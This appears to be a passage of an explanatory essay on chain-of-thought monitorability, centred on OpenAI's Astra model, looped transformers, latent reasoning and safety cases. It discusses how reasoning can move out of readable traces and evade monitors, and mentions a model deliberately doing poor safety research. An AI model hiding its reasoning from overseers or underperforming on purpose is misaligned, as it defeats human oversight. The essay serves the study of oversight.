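Shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer.

A looped transformer does latent reasoning by sending its internal numbers through some of its layers several times, instead of once, before writing each token. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a network with four layers that repeats the middle two. The numbers pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network performs eight layers of computation with the parameters of four.

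A more radical design would pass the internal numbers from one step of reasoning to the next without writing a token in between. Such a model could do a computation of any length without leaving a readable trace, so the argument from serial depth would no longer apply to it. A looped transformer still has to write a token after a limited number of loops, so long computations must pass through the text.

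Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to design changes like looping.

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping does not itself suppress the written trace. It allows more computation before each token, but so does making a model larger. On this view, a 60-layer network run twice is no more worrying than a 120-layer network run once.

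The comparison is fair for a fixed depth, but loops are easier to add. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary network has to train one, at greater expense, but may be able to raise the number of loops in a looped network after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who asks whether OpenAI has such a "dial" and has merely set it low. The post also mentions a small research model that could use up to 64 loops. Larger published models have used only two to four, according to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post. It is unknown whether many loops would be worthwhile in a model of Astra's size.

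Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets. If competitors copy the technique and take it further, models could eventually do most of their reasoning where people can't read it.

### Leaving the trace alone

The most direct way to protect traces is to leave them ungraded, but Korbak and colleagues do not recommend an absolute rule against grading. Grading the steps might make a model's reasoning safer and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if grading greatly improved the model's behaviour.

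Even when traces are not graded, rewards for the reply can affect them. Korbak and colleagues also considered asking developers to show traces to users, who could then report problems. They made no recommendation for or against this, because embarrassing traces would give companies a reason to train the model to write more presentable ones. Astra's case suggests that avoiding direct grading is not enough, since OpenAI believes the model's control over its trace increased without significant direct grading.

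Developers could also start with readable training data, but DeepSeek still had to reward a smaller model for keeping to one language. That reward is a form of grading, though probably a mild one, since a model can describe its real reasoning in either language. Readable text may also reduce accuracy, as it did in the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues.

OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase control, and returning to human-written solutions would avoid relying on it. But models usually learned less from human solutions than from model-generated ones, and a more human style would not make a model depend on its trace or ensure that the trace reflects its reasoning accurately.

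### Limiting how much a model can do unseen

A limit on latent reasoning would directly protect the necessity argument, but the right limit is hard to determine. Fabien Roger, a researcher quoted in the forum post, suggests a threshold of 100,000 consecutive operations without the information passing through words. He counts about 400 operations in one pass through GPT-3, so a looped network of that depth could run 250 times without exceeding the threshold.

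Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute objects that limits of this kind are too loose. Experts on the theory of computation have told him that restricting depth has a large effect only when the limit is very low. The post adds a rough estimate from experiments on open models, where 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon without written reasoning. Its author is not very confident in the figure, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. If the estimate is roughly right, a model up to twice as deep as GPT-4 could do much more than GPT-4 without writing out any reasoning.

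Depth is only part of the problem, since OpenAI found that better pretraining also improves what a model can do without writing a trace. A developer could accept the monitorability tax and use a smaller model that writes more. Users would wait longer, and the developer would pay for more computation on every request. A company that did this alone could lose customers to competitors. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that such a tax might become necessary for high-stakes uses, but its next flagship models moved towards shorter traces.

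### Publishing the measurements

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each new model and consider them before releasing it. A developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training, or reject a design that made traces less informative. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the Korbak paper. OpenAI published detailed results for Astra, including unfavourable ones, and released the model anyway, mainly because it behaved better.

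Publication is most useful when outsiders can check the results. The AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing it as an agent, and those tests are the most relevant to oversight. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who both joined the company after writing the paper. According to *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had raised concerns about whether OpenAI's models would stay legible. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. Whichever side is right, the dispute shows how much the public depends on information from inside the company.

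Simpler measurements would let more people check traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an ordinary language model to rate a trace for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the trace includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. This is inexpensive to run and would quickly reveal Astra's empty traces. But a model using the total-first method would get full marks for its three lines of addition, because they are clear and complete. The ratings can show that a trace has become less informative, but a high rating doesn't show that the model used the trace.

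### Losing traces in later fine-tuning

Even if a developer releases a model with informative traces, a company that fine-tunes it can remove them by accident. Suppose the company trains the model on thousands of customer questions, each paired with a good reply and no trace. The fine-tuning loss rewards the model for reproducing these examples. If the model initially has a 5% chance of starting its reply immediately, doing so adds about 3.0 to the loss. Raising the chance to 95% reduces this to about 0.05, so training pushes the model to skip the trace even though nobody has graded the reasoning or tried to hide it.

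Training examples that include traces may not fully prevent this. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote less after Fan and colleagues fine-tuned it on traces, and the models Singh and colleagues studied could eventually do practised tasks without written steps. Neither study measured monitorability, but shorter traces accounted for most of the problem with Astra.

The obvious precaution is to have the original model write a trace for each training example and include it in the data. This makes training more expensive, and a trace written to fit a known reply may explain that reply without showing how a model would reach it. A customer who cares about oversight would also have to repeat the monitorability tests, because the developer's published results apply only to the original model. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and fine-tune, cannot enforce either step.

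### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines a safety case in which the developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without using a chain of thought, and that when the model does use one, a monitor can understand the reasoning in it.

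Astra makes the first part harder to establish. A limit on what it can do in one pass is also not enough for an agent, which can take many actions and respond to the result of each. Monitors can watch those actions too, and OpenAI expects them to recognise many highly destructive ones without reading the model's reasoning. Subtle misconduct is harder to detect. For example, if a model does poor safety research, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose.

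For the second part, the roadmap includes training another model to translate traces that are no longer readable. A fluent translation could still be wrong, so developers would need an independent way to check it. Evidence from the network's internal numbers might help, but the tools for reading them still miss much of the computation.

OpenAI is studying monitors that use these internal numbers and training that encourages models to confess misconduct. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Korbak and colleagues recommend reading traces only alongside other safety measures, because a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.
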